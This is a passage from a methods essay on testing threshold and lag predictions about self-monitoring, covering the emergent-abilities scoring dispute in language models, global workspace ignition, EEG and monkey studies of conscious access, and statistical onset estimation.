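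Even a continuous score can make steady improvement look like a threshold. The probability of a token is exp(−loss), so if the loss falls steadily from 8 to 0, the probability stays below 5% until the loss reaches 3, then climbs to 100%. A sudden rise in probability is better evidence of a threshold if the loss also drops suddenly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A dispute about language models centred on these artefacts. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined *emergent abilities* as those that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was a prominent example. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the apparent jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests,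 more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, both all-or-nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs. GPT-3 models seemed to suddenly gain the ability to give four- or five-digit answers when only a perfect answer counted, but they improved smoothly when the score was the number of wrong digits. When tested on more questions, even the smallest model proved to be above chance. In LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-processing networks appear to suddenly gain an ability by choosing a suitable score.

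This is strong evidence that the scoring artefact was common, but weaker evidence that every real change was smooth. Only four GPT-3 models were available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a curve through their results could miss an abrupt change.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offered a counterexample. It compared models by their loss on training text instead of their size. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, performance began to improve markedly only once the loss fell below a certain point. This held for accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score.

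Another criticism concerned the *emergence score*, a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across BIG-Bench. It divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared difference). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 and the typical change is 10, so the score is 8.5, which is below Schaeffer and colleagues' cut-off for emergence despite the leap at the end. By the same formula, eleven models that improve in equal steps from 0% to 100% score 10. The formula can thus score steady improvement higher than a sudden jump when the steady series includes more models.

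Later work found that irregular growth is common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined an earlier set of experiments and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Changing the experimental setting could also make a predictable trend irregular. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for breaks that occur at the same time in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Breaks that coincide in this way are unlikely to be scoring artefacts, but establishing a phase transition in the strict sense would also require evidence that they get sharper in larger models.

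Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful models and their average score mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could have seen a jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the seeds. A more abrupt change occurred at a smaller size. No model succeeded below a minimum size, and a separate cluster of successful models appeared as soon as models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer.

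Baherwani and colleagues provided evidence of a change inside the models. They inserted a model's post-jump attention patterns, which determine how it combines information from different tokens, into the checkpoint just before the jump. This restored most of the missing performance, so the jump corresponded to something the model had newly learned. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that carefully chosen measures can reduce the irregularities but not eliminate them. A sudden gain in a language model's self-monitoring could therefore be real, but an all-or-nothing score from one model per size wouldn't be enough to show that it was.

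### Ignition as a change in alignment

The definition of ignition as a "sudden, self-sustaining spread" is compatible with several kinds of threshold. Kanai (2026) tries to make the definition exact in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*. Kanai treats a possible workspace as a group of units that receives signals from the rest of the network and sends signals back. The rest of the network can push the group's activity in some directions more easily than in others, and changes in some directions affect the rest of the network more than changes in others.

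*Capacity*, C, is how strongly signals would pass through the group if its receiving and sending directions matched as well as possible. *Alignment*, A, is the fraction of this strength that the group achieves with the directions it has, and lies between 0 and 1. The strength achieved is

Q = C × A.

In the simplest case, with one receiving and one sending direction, A is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. If they are at right angles, the group passes on none of what it receives.

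Kanai tried this on a simulated network of 64 units. Four units designed as a workspace had a capacity of 3.70 and an alignment of 0.98. A decoy, made of two units that mostly received and two that mostly sent, had a capacity of 2.78 but an alignment of only 0.15. Counting connections in and out of the decoy would have made it look like a workspace.

Kanai proposes that ignition is a rapid rise in alignment, which turns existing capacity into actual transmission, so an increase in activity alone does not count as ignition. In recordings from four macaques, analysed in groups of four channels, deep anaesthesia roughly doubled Q while alignment fell to 0.91 of its waking value. Kanai presents these recordings as a check that the quantities can be estimated from real brains, not as a test of the theory.

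The definition specifies what changes but not how abruptly. One of Kanai's simulations has a gate with a threshold of 0.58 and a slope of 14. If the gate follows a logistic curve, its 10–90% width is 0.31, so it opens steeply but smoothly. Another simulation has two stable states. Its route for signals opens when the input rises to 0.305 and closes only when the input falls to −0.305. Both would count as ignition if the rise in alignment is "rapid", but Kanai doesn't say how fast that is. Experimenters also have to choose the group of units and the time window, and Kanai wants them to specify the group and its input and output channels before they examine the data. Alignment concerns global availability, so predicting a jump in self-monitoring from it would require a further assumption linking the two.

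### A general criterion

The wording below is for a steep rise. The bracketed values are examples for the invented prediction. An experimenter would replace them before training the networks for the test.

To predict a threshold transition, we could state, for example, that as workspace size increases from 8 to 64 units, type-2 AUROC will rise by at least 0.10 in networks with equal first-order accuracy, and that the 10–90% width of the rise will be at most one doubling of workspace size. We would test this by training 20 new networks at each of 13 sizes, a quarter of a doubling apart, and publishing every network's score. We would estimate the rise and its width from a logistic curve. The prediction is supported if the 95% confidence interval for the rise is entirely above 0.10 and the interval for the width is entirely below one doubling. It is refuted if the interval for the rise is entirely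 below 0.10 or the interval for the width is entirely above one doubling. It is undecided if there is any other result or if too few networks learn the first-order task.

Predicting clusters, two stable states or a transition that sharpens with size requires an additional condition. If the results fit neither description in the table, the additional claim remains undecided.

| Additional claim | Supported if | Refuted if |
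|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | at sizes inside the transition, the dip test rejects a single cluster and two bell curves predict held-out networks better than one | the dip test does not reject a single cluster, although in simulations it detects clusters [0.10] apart at least [95%] of the time |
| Two stable states | at some level of the variable, low and high starts settle more than [0.10] apart, with the whole confidence interval above that value | at every level, the interval for the gap is entirely below [0.10] |
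| Sharpening with size | the width shrinks by more than [20%] each time [the number of units outside the workspace] doubles, with the whole interval above that value | the interval for the shrinkage is entirely below [20%] |

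## Does brain activity jump when a stimulus becomes conscious?

Global workspace theory predicts a jump. Activity from a weak stimulus should stay local and fade, while activity from a slightly stronger one should ignite and spread throughout the workspace. To test this, researchers present stimuli near the limit of perception, ask people what they noticed and record their brain activity. These experiments mostly test global availability, meaning whether a person can report a stimulus, rather than whether the person can tell correct answers from errors. But ignition is the best-studied threshold that any theory of consciousness predicts, so the experiments show how hard it is to establish such a threshold.

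### All-or-none reports

When people watch a rapid stream of items for two targets, they often miss the second if it appears a few hundred milliseconds after the first. Psychologists call this the *attentional blink*. In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) asked participants to rate on a continuous scale how visible the second target, a word, had been. Participants used the scale in an all-or-none fashion, giving ratings near either end rather than in the middle. They either identified a word during the blink as well as they did outside it, or did not detect it at all.

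The ratings are evidence that people's reports fall into two clusters. Sergent and Dehaene called this split a bifurcation, but ratings can't show how many stable states the brain has. The split could have arisen during perception or only when participants decided where to put the cursor.

In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) looked for a similar split in the brain. They recorded scalp voltages from 12 people who were shown a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask of letters. The mask came 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset, and the sooner it came, the harder the digit was to see. Participants said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then rated its visibility on a 21-position scale. The ratings again formed two clusters, and most of the change from unseen to seen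 occurred as the interval increased from 33 to 66 milliseconds.

Del Cul and colleagues then checked which brain responses followed the same S-shaped curve. They compared how much each response grew as the interval rose from 33 to 66 milliseconds with its combined growth from 16 to 33 and from 66 to 83. If a response grew in a straight line, the two amounts would be about equal, since both cover about 33 milliseconds. Of five responses to the digit, only the P3, a positive voltage that peaked about 370 milliseconds after the digit, grew significantly more in the middle range. With the interval fixed at 50 milliseconds, the P3 was also the only response that differed between seen and unseen digits.

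These results support a steep rise in the average P3. Del Cul and colleagues acknowledged that they had run many comparisons and that the statistics were weak, but they thought a false positive unlikely because two separate analyses pointed to the P3. Their averages don't show whether the P3 itself had two levels. The researchers also found that unseen digits at 50 milliseconds produced a larger P3 than the mask alone, so there was some late activity even when the digit was unseen.

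### How a cut-off can imitate ignition

A continuous brain response with a fixed decision cut-off can produce much the same results. Suppose the response on each trial equals the stimulus strength plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a person says "seen" whenever the response exceeds 2. At strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the person will say "seen" on 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% of trials. The percentage of "seen" reports follows an S-shaped curve even though the average response rises in a straight line.

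Sorting the trials by report also creates a difference in brain activity. At strength 2, the average response is 2.8 on seen trials and 1.2 on unseen trials. This difference arises without any ignition, because the trials on which noise raised the response ended up in the "seen" group. If the response also grew slowly for weak and strong stimuli and quickly in between, its average would be S-shaped and would pass both of Del Cul and colleagues' tests.

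Suppose instead that the stimulus ignites a response of 4 on some trials and produces no response on the others, with the same noise added. The person reports the stimulus on exactly the trials with ignition. The table compares the two models when they give the same reports.

| Strength of stimulus | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials reported as seen, both models | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
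| Cut-off: standard deviation across trials | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ignition: standard deviation across trials | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Cut-off: average response on unseen trials | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Ignition: average response on unseen trials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can distinguish them by measuring how much responses to the same stimulus vary from trial to trial. With ignition, responses vary most when people see the stimulus about half the time, because those trials are a mixture of high and low responses. Responses on unseen trials should also look the same however strong the stimulus was.

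Even this pattern would not prove that two stable states exist. A smooth but very steep amplifier would turn slightly different inputs into either a high or a low response, so noise that enters before the amplifier would also produce two clusters.

### Two clusters in responses to faint sounds

*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) measured this spread. Twenty people heard vowels in continuous noise at five levels, from −13 to −5 decibels relative to the noise, as well as noise alone, with 160 trials of each kind. In one session, they identified the vowel and rated how audible it was. In another, they heard the same sounds without a task.

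To measure the brain's response on single trials, Sergent and colleagues trained a classifier for each person to distinguish the loudest vowels from noise with no vowel, using all 64 electrodes. They used a trial's distance from the classifier's dividing line as the size of the response. Until about 200 milliseconds after the sound, the spread of responses across trials was the same at every loudness level or grew slightly with loudness. After that, the spread was largest at the middle loudness levels, where the responses formed two clusters.

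They also fitted a two-state model and a smooth, single-cluster model to some of the trials and compared how well each predicted the rest. The single-cluster model did better in the first 250 milliseconds. For most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds, the two-state model had a more than 95% probability of being the best model for more people than either the single-cluster model or a model in which loudness had no effect. The two-state model also predicted which sounds a person would report hearing, with an area under the curve above 0.75, even though they had fitted it without using any reports.

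The evidence from unheard sounds is less decisive. Loudness affected the response differently on heard and unheard trials (p = 0.011), as the two-state model predicts. But the model also predicts no effect of loudness on unheard trials, and a difference between two slopes doesn't establish that one of them is zero. Establishing that would require defining the smallest effect that counts and showing that the confidence interval for the unheard trials lies entirely below it.

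The experiment by Sergent and colleagues supports the view that brain responses to the same stimulus fall into two clusters. It doesn't support a sharp threshold in loudness, because the share of sounds that participants heard rose gradually as loudness increased. It also doesn't show whether the brain has two stable states, because the researchers did not start it from high and low activity and check whether it settled at different levels.

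### Taking away the report

A decision cut-off can also create two real clusters of brain activity. Once a person has decided between "heard" and "not heard", the activity that prepares the answer may differ sharply between the two, even if perception was continuous. Measuring the spread across trials can't rule this out, because the late response would have two levels in either case. Sergent and colleagues included the session without a task for this reason.

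The P3-like response disappeared when participants had nothing to report, but a different late response remained, and its spread again peaked at middle levels of loudness. When occasionally asked what was on their mind, participants chose the sound 19% of the time. The two-state model predicted these answers from the preceding brain activity. Seven people who did only the session without a task showed the same late activity, so it can't have been a habit left over from the detection task.

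Sergent and colleagues concluded that the P3 reflects decisions, not conscious access. They proposed that, without a task, the brain shares the stimulus across a "global playground", which becomes a workspace when there is something to decide. The philosopher Ned Block also considers the playground a better account of access than the workspace. But scalp recordings locate activity poorly, so Sergent and colleagues could not rule out that the late response came only from the temporal lobes, near the auditory cortex. If it did, it would not be the brain-wide spread that ignition requires.

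Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, ran a preregistered version of the masking experiment with faces and a final sample of 25 people. The mask followed the face after 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds. In half of the blocks, participants reported whether they had seen a face. In the other half, they watched for green rings and the faces were irrelevant. The P3b, a late part of the P3, appeared only when people reported the faces. Without reports, the signal that followed the S-shaped curve was a voltage over the front and centre of the head at about 250 to 300 milliseconds. Cohen and colleagues call it the N2, but it is different from the N2 that Del Cul and colleagues recorded further back on the head.

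This supports a steep rise in an average response without report, but it leaves open whether individual responses formed two clusters. The criterion also relied partly on finding no difference between neighbouring intervals, and noisy recordings can hide a real difference. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, raise a similar problem for signals that seem to vanish without report, since scalp electrodes could miss a brief effect that persists in a small group of neurons. They add that recordings inside the brains of other animals have found prefrontal activity without report that scalp recordings did not readily show.

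Removing the instruction to report does not remove every decision. Cohen and colleagues note that people may still silently name the faces or think about them.

### Where weak signals are lost

van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, recorded directly from neurons in monkeys. A faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds on half of the trials. After a delay, the monkey looked at the place where the circle had been, or at a separate dot to indicate that there had been none. The contrast varied, and van Vugt and colleagues grouped the circles as difficult, intermediate or easy, with boundaries at the contrasts that the monkeys detected 40% and 80% of the time.

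The researchers compared activity on missed and detected trials with the same contrast in three areas of the cortex. V1 is the first visual area, V4 is a later one, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is involved in planning eye movements. For difficult circles, V1 activity on missed trials was 46% of its level on detected trials, and V4 activity was only 14%. For easy circles, V4 activity on missed trials was 83% of its detected level, but prefrontal activity was 22%. The faintest signals thus tended to fade at earlier stages than stronger ones. Similarly, when the researchers electrically stimulated V1 to evoke a flash of light, V4 responded less on trials when the monkeys missed the flash.

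This experiment shows where the signal was lost more clearly than it shows a jump. V4 responded at least as strongly to easy circles the monkeys missed as to difficult ones they detected, so no fixed cut-off on V4 activity could explain the reports. Prefrontal activity matched the reports at every contrast, but averages of trials sorted by report would differ even if prefrontal activity varied continuously. The prefrontal neurons also help plan the eye movement the monkeys used to answer, and van Vugt and colleagues accept that this might be enough to explain their results.

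Van Vugt and colleagues combined the two explanations in a model with five brain areas. Strong connections between the parietal and frontal cortex make activity in the model self-sustaining once it passes a certain level, and this ignition point is also the decision cut-off. Random fluctuations sometimes push activity past it when there is no stimulus, which produces a false alarm. The monkeys' neurons were indeed slightly more active before false alarms than before correct rejections. The model reproduces the recordings fairly well, so ignition could explain them, but the researchers did not test whether a model without ignition would do as well.

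Where the self-sustaining activity begins is also uncertain. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* presents a network model based on recordings from mice. In that model, late activity in V1 requires the prefrontal cortex, but the parietal cortex alone ultimately determines whether it occurs.

### The case for graded awareness

People often describe seeing something faintly or only in part. In *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard (2006) disagreed with Sergent and Dehaene's conclusion and argued that conscious perception is a continuum of clarity, with vague experiences at its fringe. Overgaard also compared different methods of reporting.

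One of these methods is the *Perceptual Awareness Scale*, which Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard introduced in 2004. Its four levels are "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience". They derived these levels by asking people to describe, in their own categories, how clearly they had seen briefly flashed figures. People used the middle levels, and their answers about the figures tended to be more accurate at higher levels. If the middle levels had been arbitrary labels for guesses, accuracy should not have risen like this.

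The choice of scale can make experience look more all-or-none or more graded than it is. Sergent and colleagues told their participants to choose zero on the scale if they heard nothing, the left half if they doubted that there was a vowel, and the right half if they were certain. Someone who was rarely in doubt would leave most of the left half empty, even if audibility varied smoothly. The ratings did form one cluster near zero and another above the middle. Conversely, a scale with four named levels encourages people to use all four, and someone with only two kinds of experience might use the middle levels when unsure how to classify a particular experience.

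How abruptly reported visibility rises also depends on the task. In a 2013 experiment, Bert Windey, Wim Gevers and Axel Cleeremans flashed coloured digits and asked people to judge either their colour or whether they were larger than 5. Visibility ratings rose more gradually when people judged the colour, although the stimuli were the same. On this basis, Windey and Cleeremans (2015) argue in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon* that experience of simple features such as colour is graded, while experience of meaning is all-or-none.

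This would explain why experiments with words and digits found two clusters. But Sergent and colleagues again found two clusters of brain responses when they repeated their experiment on five people using pure tones, which have no meaning. Five people are too few to settle the matter, and the task was still a choice between two categories, high and low.

Sorting trials by report also creates a problem because the groups depend on each person's response bias. A reviewer of *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* pointed out that it also leaves unequal numbers of trials in the two groups, which can bias a classifier toward the larger one.

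### The workspace theorists' reply

Workspace theorists can accommodate much of this evidence. Del Cul and colleagues suggest that the brain's early responses change gradually as the digit and the mask compete, but that the end result is either "seen" or "not seen". In Sergent and colleagues' two-state model, the response grows with loudness once a sound has become conscious. People could therefore experience a loud vowel more vividly than a faint one and still have a sharp boundary between hearing something and hearing nothing.

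Sid Kouider and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2010, the *partial awareness* hypothesis. A person may become conscious of some features of a stimulus and miss others, for example by recognising a few letters but not the word. Awareness of each feature is all-or-none, but the whole experience appears graded. If a stimulus had ten features and each independently became conscious half the time, the person would be aware of three to seven of them on 89% of trials, and would mostly use the middle of a visibility scale.

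The hypothesis is plausible, but it makes all-or-none access harder to refute, because a theorist can always explain graded ratings by dividing the stimulus into more features. To test all-or-none access, the experimenter has to choose a single feature in advance, such as one letter, and ask only about that. All-or-none access predicts that brain responses to the letter at a fixed strength will form two clusters, whether or not participants have to report it, and that the response on missed trials will not grow with the letter's strength. If an experiment precise enough to detect two clusters finds only one, which shifts steadily upward as the letter gets stronger, the prediction has failed for that feature.

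## What counts as a measurable lag?

The invented prediction also says that monitoring will trail competence. This is a claim about a *lag*, the difference between the onsets of two processes:

lag = onset of monitoring − onset of the first-order process.

To make the claim testable, the experimenter has to choose a unit and an onset rule for each process, set the smallest lag that counts, and estimate the uncertainty in the measured lag. For example, suppose each process is defined as beginning when its curve is halfway through its rise, and the prediction is that monitoring will begin 500 to 5,000 training steps after competence. A 95% confidence interval of 900 to 2,100 steps would support the prediction, an interval of −200 to 300 would refute it, and an interval of 200 to 900 would leave it undecided.

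The upper limit on the lag is as important as the lower one, because without it a defender of the prediction can always say that monitoring will appear later. With a limit of 5,000 steps, the prediction fails for a network whose competence begins at step 2,500 if its type-2 AUROC is still at chance at step 7,500.

### Five units

| Unit | Example of a lag |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds | a brain signal related to confidence begins 200 ms after one related to the decision |
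| Layers | an answer is readable from layer 10 of a network, and its chance of being correct from layer 14 |
| Tokens | a language model answers at token 5 and expresses doubt at token 40 |
| Training steps | competence begins at step 2,500 and monitoring at step 5,000 |
| Model size | competence appears in networks with 8 workspace units, and monitoring only in those with 32 |

Milliseconds, layers and tokens order events within a trial, and training steps order the stages of learning. Model size doesn't order events, because a network with 32 units did not develop from one with 8.

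A lag in one unit doesn't imply a lag in another, and the two can have opposite signs. A network could learn to recognise hard questions long before it can answer any, and still compute its confidence four layers after its answer once it can do both. Layers and milliseconds aren't interchangeable either, since running a network on a computer twice as fast halves the lag in milliseconds but leaves the lag in layers unchanged. A theory that places conscious access about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus doesn't predict anything about layers or training steps, in language models or other networks, without a further assumption that relates them to milliseconds.

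### How a stronger signal seems to start earlier

Suppose two signals start at the same moment and rise toward a maximum A:

signal = A(1 − exp(−t/100 ms)).

If two signals start together and both rise as A(1 − e^(−t/100 ms)), one with A = 1 and the other with A = 2, they can still appear to have different onsets. An experimenter who defines onset as the time when a signal reaches 0.5 will calculate it as −100 ms × ln(1 − 0.5/A). This gives 69 ms for the weaker signal and 29 ms for the stronger one, a false lag of 40 ms. If the experimenter measures each signal at half its own maximum, both onsets are 69 ms and the lag disappears.

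Measuring at half the maximum can make a slower rise look like a later start. A signal that also starts at zero but rises half as fast, with 200 ms in place of 100 ms in the formula, takes 139 ms to get halfway, so it would seem to lag by 69 ms. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, points out that rules based on a share of the peak are late by definition, because they don't measure the earliest detectable difference. A prediction should therefore specify whether monitoring will start later or rise more slowly.

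Finding the halfway point also requires knowing the maximum score. In the earlier example of a network whose type-2 AUROC rose steadily from 0.50 to 0.70 over 10,000 steps, the halfway point was step 5,000. If training had continued at the same rate to step 15,000, the score would have reached 0.80 and the halfway point would have moved to step 7,500.

*Estimating the Timing of Cognitive Operations With MEG/EEG Latency Measures* (Liesefeld, 2018) compares other ways that brain researchers date a response. The time of the peak is easy to find but unreliable, since a random blip on a broad response can become its highest point. The time by which a response has accumulated half of its total area is less sensitive to blips, but it can shift if the chosen time window includes part of a neighbouring response.

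### Noise, smoothing and sampling

A signal is usually weakest when it starts, so noise tends to hide the beginning. Rousselet simulated brain recordings in which a signal began at 160 ms, with 50 trials containing the signal and 50 containing only noise. Over 10,000 repetitions, the median onset estimates from six methods were 22 to 44 ms too late.

Such delays create false lags when one process is harder to measure than the other. With the most common method, the delay was 34 ms for 50 trials per condition but 18 ms for 150. Two processes that began together would seem to be 16 ms apart if one was measured with 150 trials per condition and the other with 50. The delays cancel only if the two signals have similar shapes and noise, which accuracy and type-2 AUROC often don't. A network that answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly makes only 50 errors, so its type-2 AUROC is much noisier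 than its accuracy. A rule based on statistical significance will therefore tend to detect monitoring later.

Smoothing can make an onset appear earlier or later than it was. Suppose a score jumps at step 5,000. If each point on the curve is the average of the previous 1,000 steps, the curve gets halfway up at step 5,500. If each point is the average of the 500 steps before it and the 500 after it, the curve gets halfway up at the right step but starts to rise 500 steps too early. Both processes therefore need the same smoothing, and preferably very little.

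Coarse sampling limits the lags that any onset rule can detect. If an experimenter saves a network every 1,000 steps and first finds competence at step 3,000 and monitoring at step 4,000, the true lag could be anything from just above zero to just under 2,000 steps. Testing for a minimum lag of 500 steps requires checkpoints much less than 500 steps apart.

### How uncertain is the difference?

One person's brain recording may be too noisy to show a clear onset, while the average over 20 people is smooth. But that average gives only one lag, so it doesn't show how much the lag would vary across samples. The *jackknife* estimates this variation by leaving out one person at a time. The experimenter makes 20 averages of 19 people each and measures the lag in every one.

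These averages share most of their data, so they vary too little. In the simplest case, where the group's lag is the mean of the individual lags, leaving out someone whose lag is 190 ms above the mean changes the result by only 10 ms. The experimenter has to correct for this factor of 19. *Humans can efficiently look for but not select multiple visual objects*, a study of visual search, divides the t-statistic (the difference in onset divided by its standard error) by the number of participants minus one.

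Averaging hides the jumps of networks that learn abruptly at different times, so the experimenter can measure the lag in each network and use the *bootstrap*. The experimenter draws 20 networks at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, calculates their average lag, and repeats the process about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages is a 95% confidence interval. Each network's two curves must stay together in the draw, since a slow learner may be late in both. Rousselet recommends also redrawing the trials within each participant, so that the interval reflects noise in the individual onsets.

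Neither method removes an error that all the estimates share, so a narrow interval can still miss the true value. When Rousselet took the median onset of 20 simulated participants instead of the onset from one, the variance of the most common method's estimates fell from 166 to 14 ms², but they were still 34 ms late.

### Why a significant cluster doesn't date an onset

The most common method in that simulation was a *cluster-based permutation test*, which compares two conditions, such as seen and unseen stimuli, at every time point. Neighbouring points with a large enough difference form a cluster, and the test sums their statistics. It then shuffles the condition labels thousands of times and records the largest cluster sum each time. A cluster in the original data is significant if its sum is larger than 95% of those from the shuffled data.

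A cluster-based permutation test is a good way to find out whether conditions differ without testing hundreds of time points separately, but it doesn't establish when the difference starts. Researchers often report the start of the cluster as the start of the effect anyway. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance*, explain that the p-value applies to the cluster as a whole, and that a chance fluctuation just before the real effect can become part of the cluster. In their simulation, the estimated onset was too early in more than 20% of runs. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* recommends reporting only that the conditions differ, without claiming a specific time range.

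A p-value for each time point doesn't establish an onset, because the effect must be absent beforehand and last afterwards, and a non-significant result doesn't establish absence. Rousselet therefore also tried a *change-point* method, which directly estimates when the average or spread of a series changes. Its estimates were typically 24 ms late, and it had the smallest average error of the six methods. But it will also find an onset where there is no effect, so the experimenter first has to establish that an effect exists.

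### Early and late markers of awareness

About 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, the voltage over the back of the head is more negative when people see the stimulus than when they miss it. This difference is called the *visual awareness negativity*. Another brain response, the P3b, follows at about 300 to 500 milliseconds. Researchers disagree about which of the two marks the beginning of conscious experience.

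The early signal has strong support. Eklund and Wiens (2018), in *Visual awareness negativity is an early neural correlate of awareness*, preregistered an experiment with faint striped patches of two sizes. Using only trials on which people located the patch correctly, they compared those on which people reported being aware of it with those on which they didn't. The evidence for the early negativity was very strong for both sizes. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* varied awareness and task relevance separately, and also found the early signal to be the consistent marker of awareness.

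The P3b can vanish when people have nothing to report. Bola and Doradzińska (2021), in *Perceptual Awareness Negativity*, add that some clearly visible stimuli do not evoke it and some invisible ones do, which would make it neither necessary nor sufficient for awareness. In defence of the late signal, Ye, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *The P3 Reflects Awareness and Can Be Modulated by Confidence*, found a larger P3 when people were aware of a faint stimulus, including on trials where they were confident. But their participants had to report what they saw, so the result doesn't separate awareness from the decision to report it.

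The early negativity appears first, but that doesn't make it the right marker. Stockart and colleagues note that processes that precede an experience, such as attention, also differ between seen and unseen trials. The early signal might therefore be a prerequisite of awareness, and Bola and Doradzińska ask whether it reflects attention rather than awareness.

Establishing which signal begins first is also harder than it seems. Researchers look for a response within the ranges of 200 to 300 and 300 to 500 milliseconds, but these ranges are not estimates of when it begins. In *General Markers of Conscious Visual Perception and Their Timing*, Rutiku, Aru and Bachmann (2016) showed 18 people 70 different drawings, each for 10 milliseconds and so faintly that people saw about half. The researchers then selected 100 subsets of the trials, each with the same drawings in the seen and unseen groups,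 and estimated when the brain responses for the two groups diverged.

The P300 (also called the P3) diverged at an average of 143 ms in some subsets and 193 ms in others. The N200, a negativity similar in timing and position to the visual awareness negativity, diverged at an average of 203 or 281 ms, and in 19 subsets it was not significant. After Rutiku and colleagues filtered out noise, the averages were 232 ms for the P300 and 208 ms for the N200, so the N200 now appeared to diverge first.

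Much of the remaining variation came from response size. The P300 seemed to begin later in subsets where unseen stimuli evoked a larger response (r = 0.5), but its onset was unrelated to the timing of the peaks on individual trials. A larger response to unseen stimuli makes the difference between seen and unseen smaller, so it takes longer to become significant. This is the same artefact as in the two signals that started together. The onsets also came from cluster tests, and the final gap of 24 ms is no larger than the errors in Rousselet's simulation. The experiment is good evidence that both signals differ between seen and unseen stimuli, but weak evidence about their order.

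### When does confidence arise?

The lag between a decision and confidence in it is closer to what "monitoring trails competence" means. Pleskac and Busemeyer (2007), in *A Dynamic and Stochastic Theory of Choice, Response Time, and Confidence*, proposed a model that includes such a lag, and published its full version, two-stage dynamic signal detection, in 2010. In the first stage, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines the choice. In the second, it continues to accumulate for a time τ, after which the person reads off their confidence. *dynConfiR*, a software package for models of this kind, defines confidence in a way that is equivalent to

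confidence = R × (X(T + τ) − x₀),

where T is the time of the decision, X is the accumulated evidence, x₀ is its starting point, and R is +1 or −1 depending on the choice.

Suppose evidence starts at zero and moves toward the correct boundary at an average of 1 unit per second, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 unit after one second. With boundaries at 0.69 and −0.69, 80% of choices are correct. At the decision, the evidence for the chosen answer is 0.69 on every trial, so it gives no information about whether the choice was correct. Afterward, it tends to grow if the choice was correct and shrink if it was wrong. Type-2 AUROC τ seconds after the decision is Φ(√(2τ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

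| Delay τ | 0 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Confidence can also be informative without any delay. In a *race model*, each answer has its own counter, and the first to reach a boundary wins. The other may be close or far behind, so the gap between them is already informative when the decision is made. *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions* uses this gap to model the confidence behind early brain signals. Accurate confidence alone is therefore not evidence of a lag.

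*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* estimated the delay by fitting a model to the decisions and confidence of 15 patients. The average was 0.30 seconds after the choice, with a standard error of 0.09, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. Models that continued accumulating evidence after the decision fitted 13 of the 15 better. These results favour a lag, but less strongly than they appear to. The model allowed only delays between 0 and 1 second, so errors in the estimates could push the average above zero but never below it. An adjustable delay also gives a model more freedom to fit the data.

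What counts as a lag also depends on which event marks the decision. If someone decides at 500 ms, settles on their confidence at 650 ms and presses the button at 700 ms, confidence lags the decision by 150 ms but precedes the response by 50 ms.

An experimenter can test the second stage more directly by changing what happens in it. *Post choice information integration* (2015) reports three experiments that varied what people could perceive after they had chosen, which changed how well their confidence distinguished correct choices from errors. Information that arrives after a choice can therefore influence confidence in it, but this doesn't show that people always wait for such information before judging how confident they are.

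### From order to monitoring

Liesefeld notes that if process B emerges after process A, B cannot cause A. This helps rule out explanations, provided the estimated onsets are in the right order. But a later onset doesn't show that B monitors A. Suppose a network's answer is readable from layer 10 and its confidence from layer 14. The confidence might depend only on how difficult the question looked in layer 5. Confidence would still be higher for correct answers than for errors, since hard questions produce more errors, but it would use no information about the answer itself.

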